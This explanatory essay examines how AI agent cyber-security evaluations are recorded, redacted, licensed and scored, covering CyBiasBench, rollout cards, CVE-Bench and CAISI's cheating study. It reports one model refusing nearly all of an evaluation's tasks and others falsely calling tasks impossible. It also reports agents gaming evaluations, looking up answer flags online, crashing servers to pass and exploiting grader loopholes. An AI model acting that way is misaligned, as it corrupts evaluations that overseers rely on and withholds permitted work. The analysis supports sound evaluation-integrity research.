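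The researchers read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and noted anything odd. They then measured how common the oddities were, using message counts, keyword searches and a second language model that checked messages one at a time for statements such as a refusal.

Model B4 had the worst problem. In about 30% of its transcripts, nearly every message was a version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted this text through the flag-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The score counted these attempts as failures to solve the task, though B4 had never tried. The institute concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

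Other models gave up less openly. In 20% to 60% of their messages on ten tasks that no model solved, B1, B2 and B3 claimed that the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions. They also called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the harness was designed for a call in nearly every one. Usage-policy warnings from the developer appeared in 31% of the transcripts of B5, one of the two best models.

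The institute had set reasoning effort to "high" for every reasoning model, but A3 and A4 used hardly any reasoning tokens. Readers of a conditions sheet would have seen "high" correctly listed for both and assumed that the models reasoned at length.

These results don't show how much the scores would have changed without the faults. The institute didn't rerun the tasks with different prompts, and it only spot-checked the second model's judgments. Scanning was also fairly expensive, at about £30 to check 90 failed attempts for one statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 attempts would cost about £2,100 per statement, though successful attempts would cost less because they are shorter.

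But much of this came from simple counts. B4's refusals stood out because many of its transcripts had the same unusual length, about 800 messages. The numbers of messages, tool calls and reasoning tokens would fit in a session record, so readers could notice such a fault even if the transcripts stay private. They would still need the transcripts or a trustworthy summary to learn the cause.

### Rollout cards

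The institute could do this work only because it had saved its transcripts. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) argues that researchers should routinely publish such records. ("Rollout" is the reinforcement-learning term for a session.) New questions often arise only after a study is finished, when running the agents again may be too expensive or the original model may no longer be available.

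A rollout card is a folder that people can read without the software that produced it. It contains:

- a manifest with details of the run, the format version and hashes of the contents
- a log of events, such as messages, tool calls and their results
- lists of the subtasks and how they depended on one another
- a log of every change of state, including failures and cancellations
- annotations, where other researchers can add their own fields
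- the rules that produced each published score

Each of these rules comes with a "drops manifest" that declares what the rule left out. The manifest lists the fields and rows the rule read, the filters it applied and any structure it collapsed, such as the order of events. Software can generate the list of fields by logging what the scoring script reads. The consequences for other analyses are harder to detect, so the researchers have to declare those themselves, and readers have to trust that they did so properly.

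For entropy in CyBiasBench, a drops manifest might state that the script read the attack family of each request, skipped requests labelled "others", and ignored order, success and endpoint. It would also note that the result can't be used to study reactions to failure. A separate entry for the release would list request bodies, headers and times as missing, give the risk of misuse as the reason for withholding the bodies, and classify the remaining file as a redacted trace. Lim and colleagues already disclose most of this, but the details are spread across several appendices.

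To show that saved records are useful, Masters and colleagues re-analysed four public releases without running any agents. One result comes from GAP, a benchmark that tests whether agents refuse harmful requests and labels their written responses and tool calls separately. Of 4,855 responses with safe text, 1,002 (20.6%) came with a forbidden tool call, which a safety score based only on the text would have missed. In 997 of those 1,002 cases, the agent had refused the request in writing.

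The original report seems to have covered this already, although Masters and colleagues present it as an omission. The GAP paper's title states that safe text does not carry over to safe tool calls, and the released file already had labels for both. The exact percentage may be new. The example still shows how a reader can test one score against another when both labels are public.

The other three re-analyses are less convincing as findings about agents:

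- In MAESTRO, a collection of runs by teams of agents, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful one 11,586. Masters and colleagues suggest that coordination was a burden, but harder tasks could also cause both longer runs and more failures.
- In logs from COPRA, a system that searches for mathematical proofs, all 44 one-step searches succeeded, against 74 of the 864 longer ones. A search ends when it finds a proof, so easy problems are bound to dominate the short searches.
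- In logs from Tree-of-Thought, a search method tested here on 20 crosswords, abandoning unpromising branches reduced the average number of distinct actions from 48.65 to 28.65 and raised the average score from 0.32 to 0.44. The two versions worked on the same puzzles, which makes the comparison fairer, but 20 puzzles are few.

Masters and colleagues acknowledge that the first two of these patterns are only associations. They chose the four releases for having enough detail, so the examples can't show how often public records support new findings. They say most public releases contain only final outputs.

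The GAP result needed only two labels for each response, not complete recordings, and the whole GAP release takes up about 1.8 kilobytes per run. This is a good reason to publish something like CyBiasBench's request-level trace, even where the raw capture has to stay private, but a weaker reason to publish everything.

### The case for summaries

Full records can be large. The MAESTRO card takes about 4 megabytes per run, compared with 91 kilobytes for a benchmark of conversations with tools. At 4 megabytes each, 630 sessions would still need only about 2.5 gigabytes, so a study like CyBiasBench has no need to delete its recordings to save space. Much larger studies may have too much data to publish theirs.

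Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold recordings. They can contain passwords, access keys and details of the researchers' own systems, and removing these from free text is harder than leaving a column out of a table. Lim and colleagues strip credentials and identifiers of the test environment from their trace.

Summaries are also easier to use. A reader can open 630 session records in a spreadsheet, but needs a classifier and a lot of time to interpret raw traffic. For this reason, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025), which documents a dataset of human attackers on a practice network, provides cleaned logs and labelled events alongside the raw recordings. Publishing both is sometimes possible for AI agents too. Princeton HAL's *Cybench Leaderboard*, a public ranking of agents, lists each agent's accuracy and cost and offers the traces for download.

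Li and Storhaug (2026), in *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering*, want researchers to publish an agent's reasoning, actions and results at every step, but accept that these files can be extremely large. As a compromise, they propose that a research team could have a language model summarise each run and publish the summaries instead. Other teams could then compare a new agent with an old one without paying to rerun the old one. Such comparisons are rare. Of the 18 recent papers on software engineering agents that they reviewed, only one compared its agent with an existing one.

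Their demonstration also shows how summaries can mislead. They took ten runs in which an agent using the model Qwen3-235B had failed to identify the fix for a security flaw, along with two other agents' runs on the same cases. They used a language model to summarise each run, compare the agents case by case and find recurring patterns. Its analysis included the claim that the agent using Llama 3.3 "consistently outperforms others" because it checked basic facts first. But the cases were selected from Qwen's failures, so the other agents could only match or beat it. In the instructions for the summaries, they also told the model whether each run had succeeded and asked it to explain why, which invites an explanation that fits the outcome.

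Li and Storhaug recognise that summaries may be biased or even deceptive, but argue that others can examine the bias if researchers publish the summarising prompt, model version and settings. I don't think this is enough, because readers without the original runs can't repeat the summarising step or notice what it left out. Counts from a fixed script have a similar weakness, but they have a definite meaning and don't depend on a model's selection of what to include.

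Recording more about each session would therefore be the easiest improvement for most studies. If the CyBiasBench files don't already list the attempts and successes for each attack family, adding them in 20 columns would make most analyses possible without the trace. A few more columns could hold the numbers of messages, tool calls and refusals.

Another column should record whether the session ended normally, at a limit, in a crash or with a refusal. The published schema has no such field, and the omission is common. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents and found none that reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. Most dropped such runs without showing a count. If the table had this column and a row for every session the researchers started, readers could see whether one agent's average comes from fewer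 completed sessions than another's.

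## What to withhold from a cyber release, and what that costs

Columns for crashes and refusals are of no use to an attacker, so researchers can publish them freely. But the raw capture of a cyber session contains the attacks themselves. Lim and colleagues withhold theirs because it may hold exploit details that someone could reuse directly against vulnerable services. The risk depends on the target. An attack that relies on the particular flaws of Juice Shop or Vuln-Shop is of little use elsewhere, but anyone who still runs MLflow 2.9.2 has the same weaknesses as the test server.

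Recordings can also contain credentials, such as session cookies and passwords. Most of these are useless once the test server is gone, but a key to the research team's own model account would still work, so the team should revoke it before releasing anything that might include it.

Publication can also spoil later evaluations, since a recording of a successful attack shows other agents how to solve the task.

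### Agents that look up the answer

In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported on a search for cheating in its old evaluation transcripts. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman count an agent as cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works, making the score invalid. An agent can do this through "solution contamination", where it obtains information that reveals the answer, or "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

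Cybench's tasks come from past hacking competitions, and people have posted write-ups of many of them online. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding the flag or a walkthrough on the internet, and one in which o3 did. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched it for the usual flag format and submitted the match.

Hamin and Edelman estimate that such solutions make up at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. This is too little to change most scores, but CAISI found no other model that succeeded this way, so contamination can favour one agent over another. Attempts are much more common than successes. Every model examined for AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) sometimes tried to cheat in the UK institute's cyber tests, and searching the internet for solutions was a common method. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before publishing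 capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them.

Agents can sometimes get answers without solving the tasks even when internet access is blocked. CAISI found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could open. A model may also have seen the answers in its training data. Using tasks newer than the model prevents this, but an agent with internet access can still look up the answers during the test.

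Where researchers publish a benchmark also matters. CAISI's *Background* describes a test in which the company Scale AI caught models using their search tools to look up benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that developers share solution files only on request, or make them harder for automated programs to collect. It also encourages evaluators to publish transcripts. Public logs from the programming benchmark SWE-bench, for example, let outsiders work out how much a newly discovered loophole had affected earlier scores. These recommendations conflict because a transcript of a successful run is itself a solution. CAISI's compromise is to publish the transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest as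 a private test set.

Even the cleaned CyBiasBench table records which requests to which addresses succeeded, so an agent that read it would have some of the answers. A team that repeats the study should therefore block its agents from accessing the CyBiasBench repository.

### What CyBiasBench removes

Lim and colleagues explain why they withhold attack content, but not why they remove each of the other items. The middle column below gives the likely risk of releasing each item.

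| Removed | What it could expose | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Request and response bodies | Attack content, passwords, data from the server | The evidence behind many labels and success verdicts |
| Headers | Cookies and access tokens | Evidence about logins and sessions |
| Times | A link to logs held elsewhere | Request rates and pauses |
| Run identifiers | The team's internal records | A way to match a session to those records |
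| Other credentials and details of the environment | Accounts and the layout of the test network | Very little |

Replacing each time with the number of seconds since the start of the session would have been a milder measure that still hid when the attack took place, while preserving its pace.

The released table keeps the order of the requests, their labels and matched rules, and the path with its query string. A query string is the part of a web address after the question mark, which passes values such as a search term to the server. The sender chooses both the path and the query string, so either can carry an attack, just as the request body can.

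The paper's ethics statement says the release excludes raw exploit payloads, the parts of a request that carry out the attack. But the schema keeps the request path "with query string" and mentions no masking. Either the team edits the query strings in a step the paper doesn't describe, or some payloads remain in the public table.

Anyone with the files can test automatically whether the team masked the request addresses. Some of the classifier rules recorded for each request need only the address. The address text is probably intact if those rules still match it, and probably masked if they consistently fail to.

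Releasing unmasked query strings would do little harm here, because two of the targets are practice applications and MLflow's weaknesses are already documented. It would also let outsiders re-score part of the traffic. In a study of undisclosed flaws, the same choice could be dangerous. A safer format would keep parameter names and replace each distinct value with its own code, so readers could still see whether an agent repeated a request or changed it. The code should come from a hash with a secret key, since anyone can reverse an ordinary hash of a short value by trying likely inputs. Replacing the values wouldn't affect the study's main results, which depend on labels, outcomes and token counts.

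Outsiders can drop a rule they distrust and count the results again, but they can't confirm that the published program produced the published labels unless they have the raw capture.

The success verdicts are even harder to check. The table briefly describes the type of evidence but omits the server response that contained it. Lim and colleagues had three security experts independently label 500 requests, but only by attack family, not by whether the attack had worked. Readers therefore have to take more on trust for attack success rates than for entropy, which doesn't depend on these verdicts.

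Publishing some of the bodies would have let outsiders re-score two thirds of the study without giving them attacks on a real product. Juice Shop and Vuln-Shop account for 420 of the 630 sessions, and the team could have published the bodies for these sessions after removing credentials. However, later agents would then have a fuller answer key, and some of the attacks might work on other badly protected sites.

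### What the licences allow

Lim and colleagues release their data under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, which requires attribution (BY) and forbids commercial use (NC) and sharing modified versions (ND, for "no derivatives"). Readers may copy the files, convert them to another format and share unmodified copies. They may also modify the data for their own non-commercial use.

A reader who finds 200 mislabelled requests can correct them, recompute every table and publish the new figures with an explanation, because the licence restricts copies and adaptations of the dataset, not findings drawn from it. But the reader needs permission to post the corrected dataset, as does anyone who wants to publish the table merged with data from other studies.

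A reader could instead publish a list of session identifiers, request numbers and new labels, with a script that applies the labels to the official file. The list copies very little of the original, so it probably doesn't count as a modified version, but the law differs between countries and asking the team is safer.

The code is under the MIT License, which lets anyone change and redistribute it, even commercially, if they keep the copyright and licence notice. Other researchers may therefore publish a better classifier, but the table's licence doesn't let them publish a relabelled version of the table. This restriction adds no security, since an attacker would ignore it, and the paper doesn't explain the choice. A CC BY licence would let others publish corrected versions and require them to indicate their changes.

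### The one-day vulnerabilities paper

An earlier dispute shows what can happen when researchers withhold more than this. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested agents in an isolated environment on 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that some system's owner has not yet fixed. They took 14 from CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and one from an academic paper.

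When given a description of each vulnerability, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) at least once in five tries, and 40% of its individual runs succeeded. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one. Nine other models and two vulnerability scanners exploited none.

Fang and colleagues described the general design of their agent, which took 91 lines of code and included a terminal and web search. They withheld the prompt "for ethical reasons" but offered it on request. According to Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own* (2024), OpenAI had asked them not to disclose their prompts, to keep bad actors from replicating the experiment.

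Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, objected that the team had released no prompts, agent code or model outputs. His main concern was the agent's web search, because he found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, each linked from the official US vulnerability database. If the agent had looked them up, the 87% would measure how well it could find and apply existing instructions, not whether it could work out an attack from a description.

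Fang and colleagues stressed that 11 of their 15 flaws were newer than GPT-4's training data, and that the agent still exploited nine of those. This is good evidence that the agent had not memorised the answers, but it does not rule out that the agent found them by searching. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 one of the descriptions without search, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained.

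Rohlf showed that answers were available, but not that the agent used them, and one informal attempt is not a replication. Search also can't be the whole explanation, because the nine other models ran in the same framework and still failed. But the team could have settled much of the dispute by using the original logs to state, for each successful run, whether the agent had opened a page with a working exploit. That would not have revealed the prompt or the attack. A second set of runs without web search would have been even more informative. The team also judged success by hand and published no outputs that would let others check its verdicts.

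Fang later co-wrote CVE-Bench (2025), a benchmark of real web vulnerabilities with public tasks and scoring that outsiders can examine. CAISI uses its own version, which combines some of the public tasks with private ones. Hamin and Edelman report that in at least 4.8% of CAISI's logs, the agent passed by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. CVE-Bench's developers have since released an update that closes several loopholes. But outsiders can't learn how GPT-4 reached 87% in 2024 by running new sessions on CVE-Bench.

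### Restraint and unverifiable claims

One reason to withhold attacks is that nobody can take them back once they are published, and many systems stay unpatched long after a flaw becomes public. Agents also make attacks cheap to repeat. Fang and colleagues estimated a cost of $3.52 per run, or $8.80 per successful exploit. A good prompt may be worth more to an attacker than any single exploit, because it still works against other flaws after a patch stops the exploit.

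Rohlf replies that defenders should assume attackers already have similar tools, and that secrecy mainly deprives defenders of information. This is persuasive for exploits that an official database already links to, but less so for undisclosed flaws, where publication could give attackers something new. The prompt falls in between. Withholding it may slow an unskilled attacker, but it isn't hard for a skilled one to recreate a 91-line agent built from standard parts.

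Unverifiable claims can also do harm. Rohlf warns that publishing such results without the data can reinforce a false belief that AI models are dangerous for cyber security and need controls. He wrote this about the models of early 2024, so it is poor evidence about current ones. Later progress does not confirm the 87% either, because that was a claim about particular runs.

Daniel Kang, who co-wrote the paper, told Axios that the work was meant to show trends, though many readers took it as a strong statement about what agents could already do. But measuring a trend requires repeating the same procedure on newer models, which outsiders couldn't do without the prompt.

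A score can also understate an agent's ability. The UK AI Security Institute's transcripts showed that an agent that refuses a task can receive the same score as one that lacks the skill. If the evidence needed to detect refusals is withheld, a low score may make a capable model look safe to people outside the team.

If a flaw and its exploit are already public, a team has little reason to withhold the transcripts after removing the credentials. Transcripts that reveal an undisclosed flaw should stay private, but someone outside the team should examine them before anyone relies on the main reported number.

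### Letting others check withheld material

There are several ways to arrange this, and they differ in who gets to check and how much.

| Arrangement | Who can check | What they can check | What everyone else has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access on request | People the researchers approve | Whatever files they receive | That the researchers also approve critics |
| Gated dataset | Users who apply and gain approval | The complete gated files | That approval is fair and careful |
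| Independent re-scoring | One outside party | Labels and success verdicts against the raw capture | That party's skill and independence |
| Published hashes | Anyone who later obtains the files | Whether the files have changed | The contents |
| Private test set | The organisation that holds it | Agents' scores on tasks they can't look up | The quality of the tasks and scoring |

Access on request takes researchers little work at first, but it depends on their answering messages years later. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* makes full network recordings public for one experiment and available on request for the others.

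A gated dataset standardizes how people request access. OpenSSF instructs users of CRSBench, a benchmark in which agents find and fix software flaws, to apply on Hugging Face and wait for approval, because the download fails without it. A gate also keeps out automated collectors and most agents looking for answers, but it can't stop an approved user from sharing a copy.

Private test sets protect best against contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme of independent evaluations on blind data. For CyBiasBench, testing on a private target could show whether the agents' habits carry over to an application that no agent could have read about. But this would produce new sessions and would not check the labels of the old ones.

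These arrangements help only if somebody does the checking, and the same applies to public material, according to Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*. They reviewed 22 agent-attack studies that had released code, data or prompts, and caution that such files allow inspection but don't prove that the release is complete, that the code runs or that anyone has reproduced the results.

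Independent re-scoring would suit CyBiasBench best, since outsiders can't check its labels. The team would first publish a hash of each session's raw capture, so that it couldn't later replace a file unnoticed. It would then give the captures to an outside party under a confidentiality agreement. That party would run the published classifier on all 630 sessions and report how many labels differ from the released ones, which should be zero because the classifier is deterministic.

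A perfect match would still leave open whether the labels are correct, so the outside party should also read a random sample of requests. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the chance that a sample of $n$ requests contains no error is about

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 4.6% chance of containing no errors. The party should draw such a sample for each agent and include the success verdicts. Otherwise, errors concentrated in one agent's sessions could change the ranking while hardly affecting the overall error rate.

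## Publishing the scoring code and every rule behind the score

Outsiders can re-score withheld recordings only if they have the original scoring program and know how the researchers turned the labels into averages. Masters and colleagues call this whole procedure, including exclusions and averaging, a "reporting rule".

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues warned that agent research had no clear standard for releasing evaluation scripts, so developers often had to write their own. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems, but three lack the example tests that some agents use to check their work. The developers of the agent LATS left those three out, while the developers of LDB wrote new tests for them, and a public leaderboard listed both agents. An agent that solves 148 problems scores 90.2% out of 164 but 91.9% out of 161. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the scoring for LATS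 and for a web agent called STeP marked some incorrect solutions as correct.

### From recorded traffic to session totals

The scoring code in CyBiasBench processes a session in six steps:

1. It extracts each request and the server's response from the raw capture, including headers and bodies.
2. It compares the request with 101 rules derived from the OWASP Core Rule Set, a public collection of patterns that web firewalls use to recognise attacks.
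3. It applies 66 supplemental rules, based on public catalogues of attacks and weaknesses and a web-testing guide. These cover attack families and pages that the Core Rule Set handles poorly.
4. If the matching rules point to different attack families, it picks one by specificity and a set of tie-break rules. A request that matches no rule gets the label "others".
5. It decides whether the attempt succeeded, using the response's content and status code, changes in login state, and signs specific to each target.
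6. It adds up the session's attempts and successes, in total and for each attack family.

Each request gets only one label, so the tie-breaks can affect which attack family appears most common for an agent. For example, a login request that contains SQL injection could count as either SQL injection or authentication bypass. SQL injection is the most common family for Kimi and Gemini, and authentication bypass is the most common for GLM, so the choice of label could change these results. Readers can use the matched rules in the released trace to find such requests and count them the other way.

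The last step includes a "CSRF success-exclusion policy", which Lim and colleagues name but don't explain. CSRF (cross-site request forgery) is one of the ten attack families. In free choice, every agent that tried it has a success rate of exactly 0%, which would be expected if the scripts count CSRF attempts but never count them as successes. This may be reasonable, since CSRF works through another user's browser and these sessions seem to have no other user. But each CSRF attempt would then lower the session's ASR. For example, an agent with 10 successes in 40 attempts at other attacks has an ASR of 25%, which would drop to 20% if it also made 10 CSRF attempts.

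This could affect the study's finding that mean ASR was lower under steering for all five agents, by between 0.008 (GLM) and 0.136 (Gemini). In 45 of the 450 steered sessions, the request was for CSRF, so an agent that complied was bound to lower its score. Recomputing the drop without those sessions would show how much the policy contributes.

### Why the scripts ignore the agents' reports

The agents' own reports would be hard to compare even if they were accurate. Under two of the four prompt conditions, the report is only a table that marks whether the agent tried each technique and whether it ever worked, without counting attempts. When the prompt doesn't list attack families, agents also choose their own names for what they did. Traffic provides the same kind of evidence under all four conditions.

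Traffic is incomplete evidence, though, because an attack can affect a server in ways the server's reply doesn't show. An agent that claims success after the server returned an error is still probably wrong, but publishing the claimed successes that the verifier rejected would help readers find any that were real.

The classifier uses no language model or other learned component, so anyone who runs the same version on the same capture gets the same labels. The labels can still be wrong, since a faulty rule makes the same mistake every time. If somebody later adds firewall patterns, old sessions may get new labels, so a published score should identify the exact version of the scripts.

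### What the expert check covers

The 500 requests that the three security experts labelled came from all agents, targets and predicted attack families. Lim and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of requests on which two experts agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from how often each expert uses each label, then

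$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two experts agree on 90 of 100 requests. If both use ten labels equally often, chance agreement is 10% and kappa is 0.89. If both label 90% of the requests as SQL injection and the rest as file upload, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.44.

The three pairs of experts had kappas between 0.83 and 0.91, with a mean of 0.87. That mean corresponds to agreement on about 88% of requests if the labels were spread fairly evenly. This level of agreement suggests that the attack families are clear enough for experts to apply consistently.

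However, these kappas only measure how much the experts agreed with one another. Three experts could agree perfectly and still disagree with the classifier on a fifth of the requests. Lim and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote but don't report how often the classifier matched the majority. The paper also describes the experts as reviewing "request records and classifier labels". If they saw the classifier's label before choosing their own, they may have been more likely to choose the same one.

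The sample is also too small to reveal errors that affect only one agent on one target. Five agents, three targets and ten attack families make 150 combinations, so an even sample of 500 requests has about three from each. Releasing the majority label and the classifier's label for each sampled request would at least let readers estimate the error rate for each attack family. The release would need only request identifiers and labels, so it would not expose attack content.

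### Errors in the success verdicts

The experts did not judge whether attacks had worked, so their agreement is no evidence that the success verifier is accurate. Its errors could affect the comparison in two ways. If $t$ is an agent's true success rate, $m$ the share of successes that the verifier misses and $f$ the share of failures that it counts as successes, the measured rate is

$$t(1-m)+(1-t)f.$$

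With $m$ and $f$ both at 10%, true rates of 20% and 30% become 26% and 34%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if errors are more common in some attack families, because agents favour different families. Suppose the verifier misses no successes, but wrongly accepts 15% of the weaker agent's failures and none of the stronger agent's. The weaker agent then scores 32% and the stronger one 30%. In CyBiasBench, the mean ASRs of Claude, Gemini and GLM lie between 0.302 and 0.324, so small differences in the error rate could reorder them.

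Such errors did affect CVE-Bench, the benchmark of real web vulnerabilities. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, describe several corrections to its grading:

- In nine tasks, the grader looked for a particular command in the database log, where it could appear without ever having run. The new grader requires the agent to obtain specific data. Success rates fell by up to 32.5%.
- In three tasks, the grader checked whether anything had contacted a forbidden server. The agent could contact that server directly, without attacking the application. After the developers blocked this, success rates fell by up to 10%.
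- In two tasks, the grader had counted a failed login as a success.
- Some results had varied because the application and the grader did not always start in the same order.

The developers found the direct connection because an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for this purpose, kept passing one of the harder tasks.

The 32.5% is a fall in percentage points. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same corrections. Its abstract mentions a 33% reduction without explanation, but its introduction specifies that the reduction is "in absolute terms". From a starting score of 50%, a fall of 32.5 points leaves 17.5%, while a relative fall of 32.5% leaves about 34%.

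Neither account states whether these success rates cover the whole benchmark or only the affected tasks. Nine tasks can lower an overall score by 32.5 points only if the benchmark has at most 27 tasks. Subtracting 32.5 points from an agent's old overall score is therefore unreliable. That figure is also the maximum drop, and most agents lost less.

Scoring an agent that shouldn't succeed is a simple way to find false successes. In the airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by leaving the bookings unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses scored 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

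Researchers could test the CyBiasBench verifier with Vuln-Shop, which has a setting with stronger defences. They could send the same requests to the weak and strong versions and examine every success on the strong one. To find missed successes, they could send the weak version requests known to work on it. An empty session would not test the verifier, because it contains no attempts.

### What counts as an attempt

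CyBiasBench counts each web request as an attempt, although an agent can produce many requests with one command. Its containers include sqlmap, a program that automatically tests for SQL injection. Suppose an agent makes ten SQL injection attempts and ten cross-site scripting attempts by hand, then runs sqlmap, which sends another 180 SQL injection requests. That one decision raises the selection rate of SQL injection from 50% to 95% and lowers the entropy from 1 to 0.29.

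Counting requests is reasonable for measuring the traffic a defender would face. Counting commands might be better for measuring an agent's preferences, but this requires the agent's transcript. The released trace allows only a rough approximation, such as merging consecutive requests with the same address and label.

The score also depends on how the script treats unclassified requests. Suppose a session has 8 attempts in one attack family and 4 in each of two others. The shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. If the session also contains 20 unclassified requests and the script counts them as an eleventh class, the entropy rises to 1.66. With 100 unclassified requests it falls to 0.79, because one class now dominates. Two agents that chose their attacks in the same way would therefore get different scores if one browsed more.

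Lim and colleagues exclude these requests, which avoids this problem but also removes any attack the classifier failed to recognise. A column in the session records for the number of excluded requests per session would be useful, because an unusually high number for one agent could indicate missed attacks.

A smaller problem is how to count requests that the classifier labels "deserialization", which is separate from the ten attack families and "others". These requests make up less than 0.1% of the trace. The paper counts every request except "others" as an attempt, but its entropy formula covers only the ten attack families. If a session contains "deserialization" requests, a reader could follow the paper correctly and still get a slightly different entropy from the published one.

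### Averaging over sessions

Suppose one session has 2 successes in 4 attempts and another has 10 in 100. Their success rates are 50% and 10%, so the macro-average is 30%. The pooled rate is 12 successes in 104 attempts, or 11.5%.

The macro-average estimates the success rate of a typical session, while the pooled rate is the chance that an attempt picked at random from all the traffic succeeded. CyBiasBench uses the macro-average for ASR so that sessions with many requests don't dominate. But a session with four attempts then counts as much as one with a hundred, even though its rate is much less certain.

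The choice of average also affects how narrow Gemini appears. In an average Gemini session, two thirds of the attempts belong to that session's most common attack family, but when Lim and colleagues combine all 36 sessions, the most common family accounts for only 22.7% of attempts. Both figures can be correct because different sessions can concentrate on different families. For example, if one session contains only SQL injection and an equally long one contains only file uploads, each has an entropy of 0, but their combined attempts have an entropy of 1.

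The published figures give a lower limit on Gemini's combined entropy. If no attack family exceeds 22.7%, the most uneven possible allocation is 22.7% to each of four attack families and the remaining 9.2% to a fifth, which has an entropy of 2.26, twice Gemini's session average of 1.122. Gemini therefore concentrates on a few attack families in each session, but not always on the same ones, perhaps partly because the targets differ.

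The same reasoning applies to the 2.3-fold difference between the highest and lowest mean entropy. When attempts are combined, the largest shares published for the five agents imply that this ratio can't exceed about 1.8. The session average is a defensible way to describe how an agent behaves in a single test, but it doesn't measure the agent's whole repertoire.

An agent's success rate for an attack family it never tried is undefined. Lim and colleagues state that they leave such cases out of the correlations for free choice. In steered sessions, however, they set the success rate for a requested attack family to zero if the agent never tried it, so ignoring the request looks the same as trying and failing.

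Gemini never tried one of the ten attack families in free choice, so only 49 of the 50 agent–attack-family cells can have a free-choice success rate. Yet the paper lists 50 cells for every correlation. One cell is unlikely to change the conclusions, but a reader who wants to reproduce the exact numbers has to check how the scripts handle the missing rate.

### Blocked attempts

Safety policies sometimes stop an agent from making a real attempt at a task. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 203 cyber tasks and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. In two harnesses, Codex CLI and Claude Code, safety policies blocked all three attempts at some tasks, and the paper excluded those tasks from the scores. The last column below shows the scores with those tasks counted as failures.

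| Model | Harness | Published score | Blocked tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Codex CLI | 81 of 181 (44.8%) | 81 of 203 (39.9%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Inspect ReAct | 86 of 203 (42.4%) | 86 of 203 (42.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 86 of 197 (43.7%) | 86 of 203 (42.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Inspect ReAct | 82 of 203 (40.4%) | 82 of 203 (40.4%) |

The change reverses the order of the two harnesses for GPT-5.6-sol. For Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 3.3 points to 2.0.

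Dividing by all 203 tasks measures how much somebody could accomplish with the product as it is, including its safety policies. Dividing by 181 gives the success rate on tasks where the agent could make at least one attempt. This comes closer to measuring skill, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the excluded ones. Blocking also still affects this rate, because a task with two blocked attempts is counted even though the agent had only one real chance at it.

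Comparing 44.8% with 42.4% isn't a fair test of skill under either denominator, because the two harnesses have different sets of tasks. It would be fairer to score both on the 181 tasks that Codex CLI could attempt. The published totals don't show how many of the 22 excluded tasks Inspect ReAct solved. Codex CLI would be ahead on the shared tasks if Inspect ReAct solved more than five of the excluded ones, and behind if it solved fewer than five. At its average success rate, Inspect ReAct would have solved about nine.

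Reporting the counts separately would let readers choose their own denominator. For Codex CLI, the counts would be 81 tasks solved, 100 attempted but not solved, and 22 blocked.

CyBiasBench has the same problem when a session contains no classified attempts, for example because the model refused. The session's ASR would be zero divided by zero, and Lim and colleagues don't state how they handle this. If 4 of an agent's 36 sessions were empty and the others averaged 30%, the agent would score 30% if the empty sessions were excluded and 26.7% if they counted as zero.

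### How much reporting rules matter in other studies

None of the 50 repositories that Masters and colleagues audited showed failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. In 31 cases the code dropped failures without a visible count, in 11 it silently included them in the score, and in 9 it logged them somewhere else. (These add up to 51 because one repository has two scoring methods.) If 20 of 100 runs crash and 40 succeed, the score is 50% when the code drops the crashes and 40% when it counts them as failures. The researchers selected popular repositories, so the audit can't show how common each practice is in the whole field.

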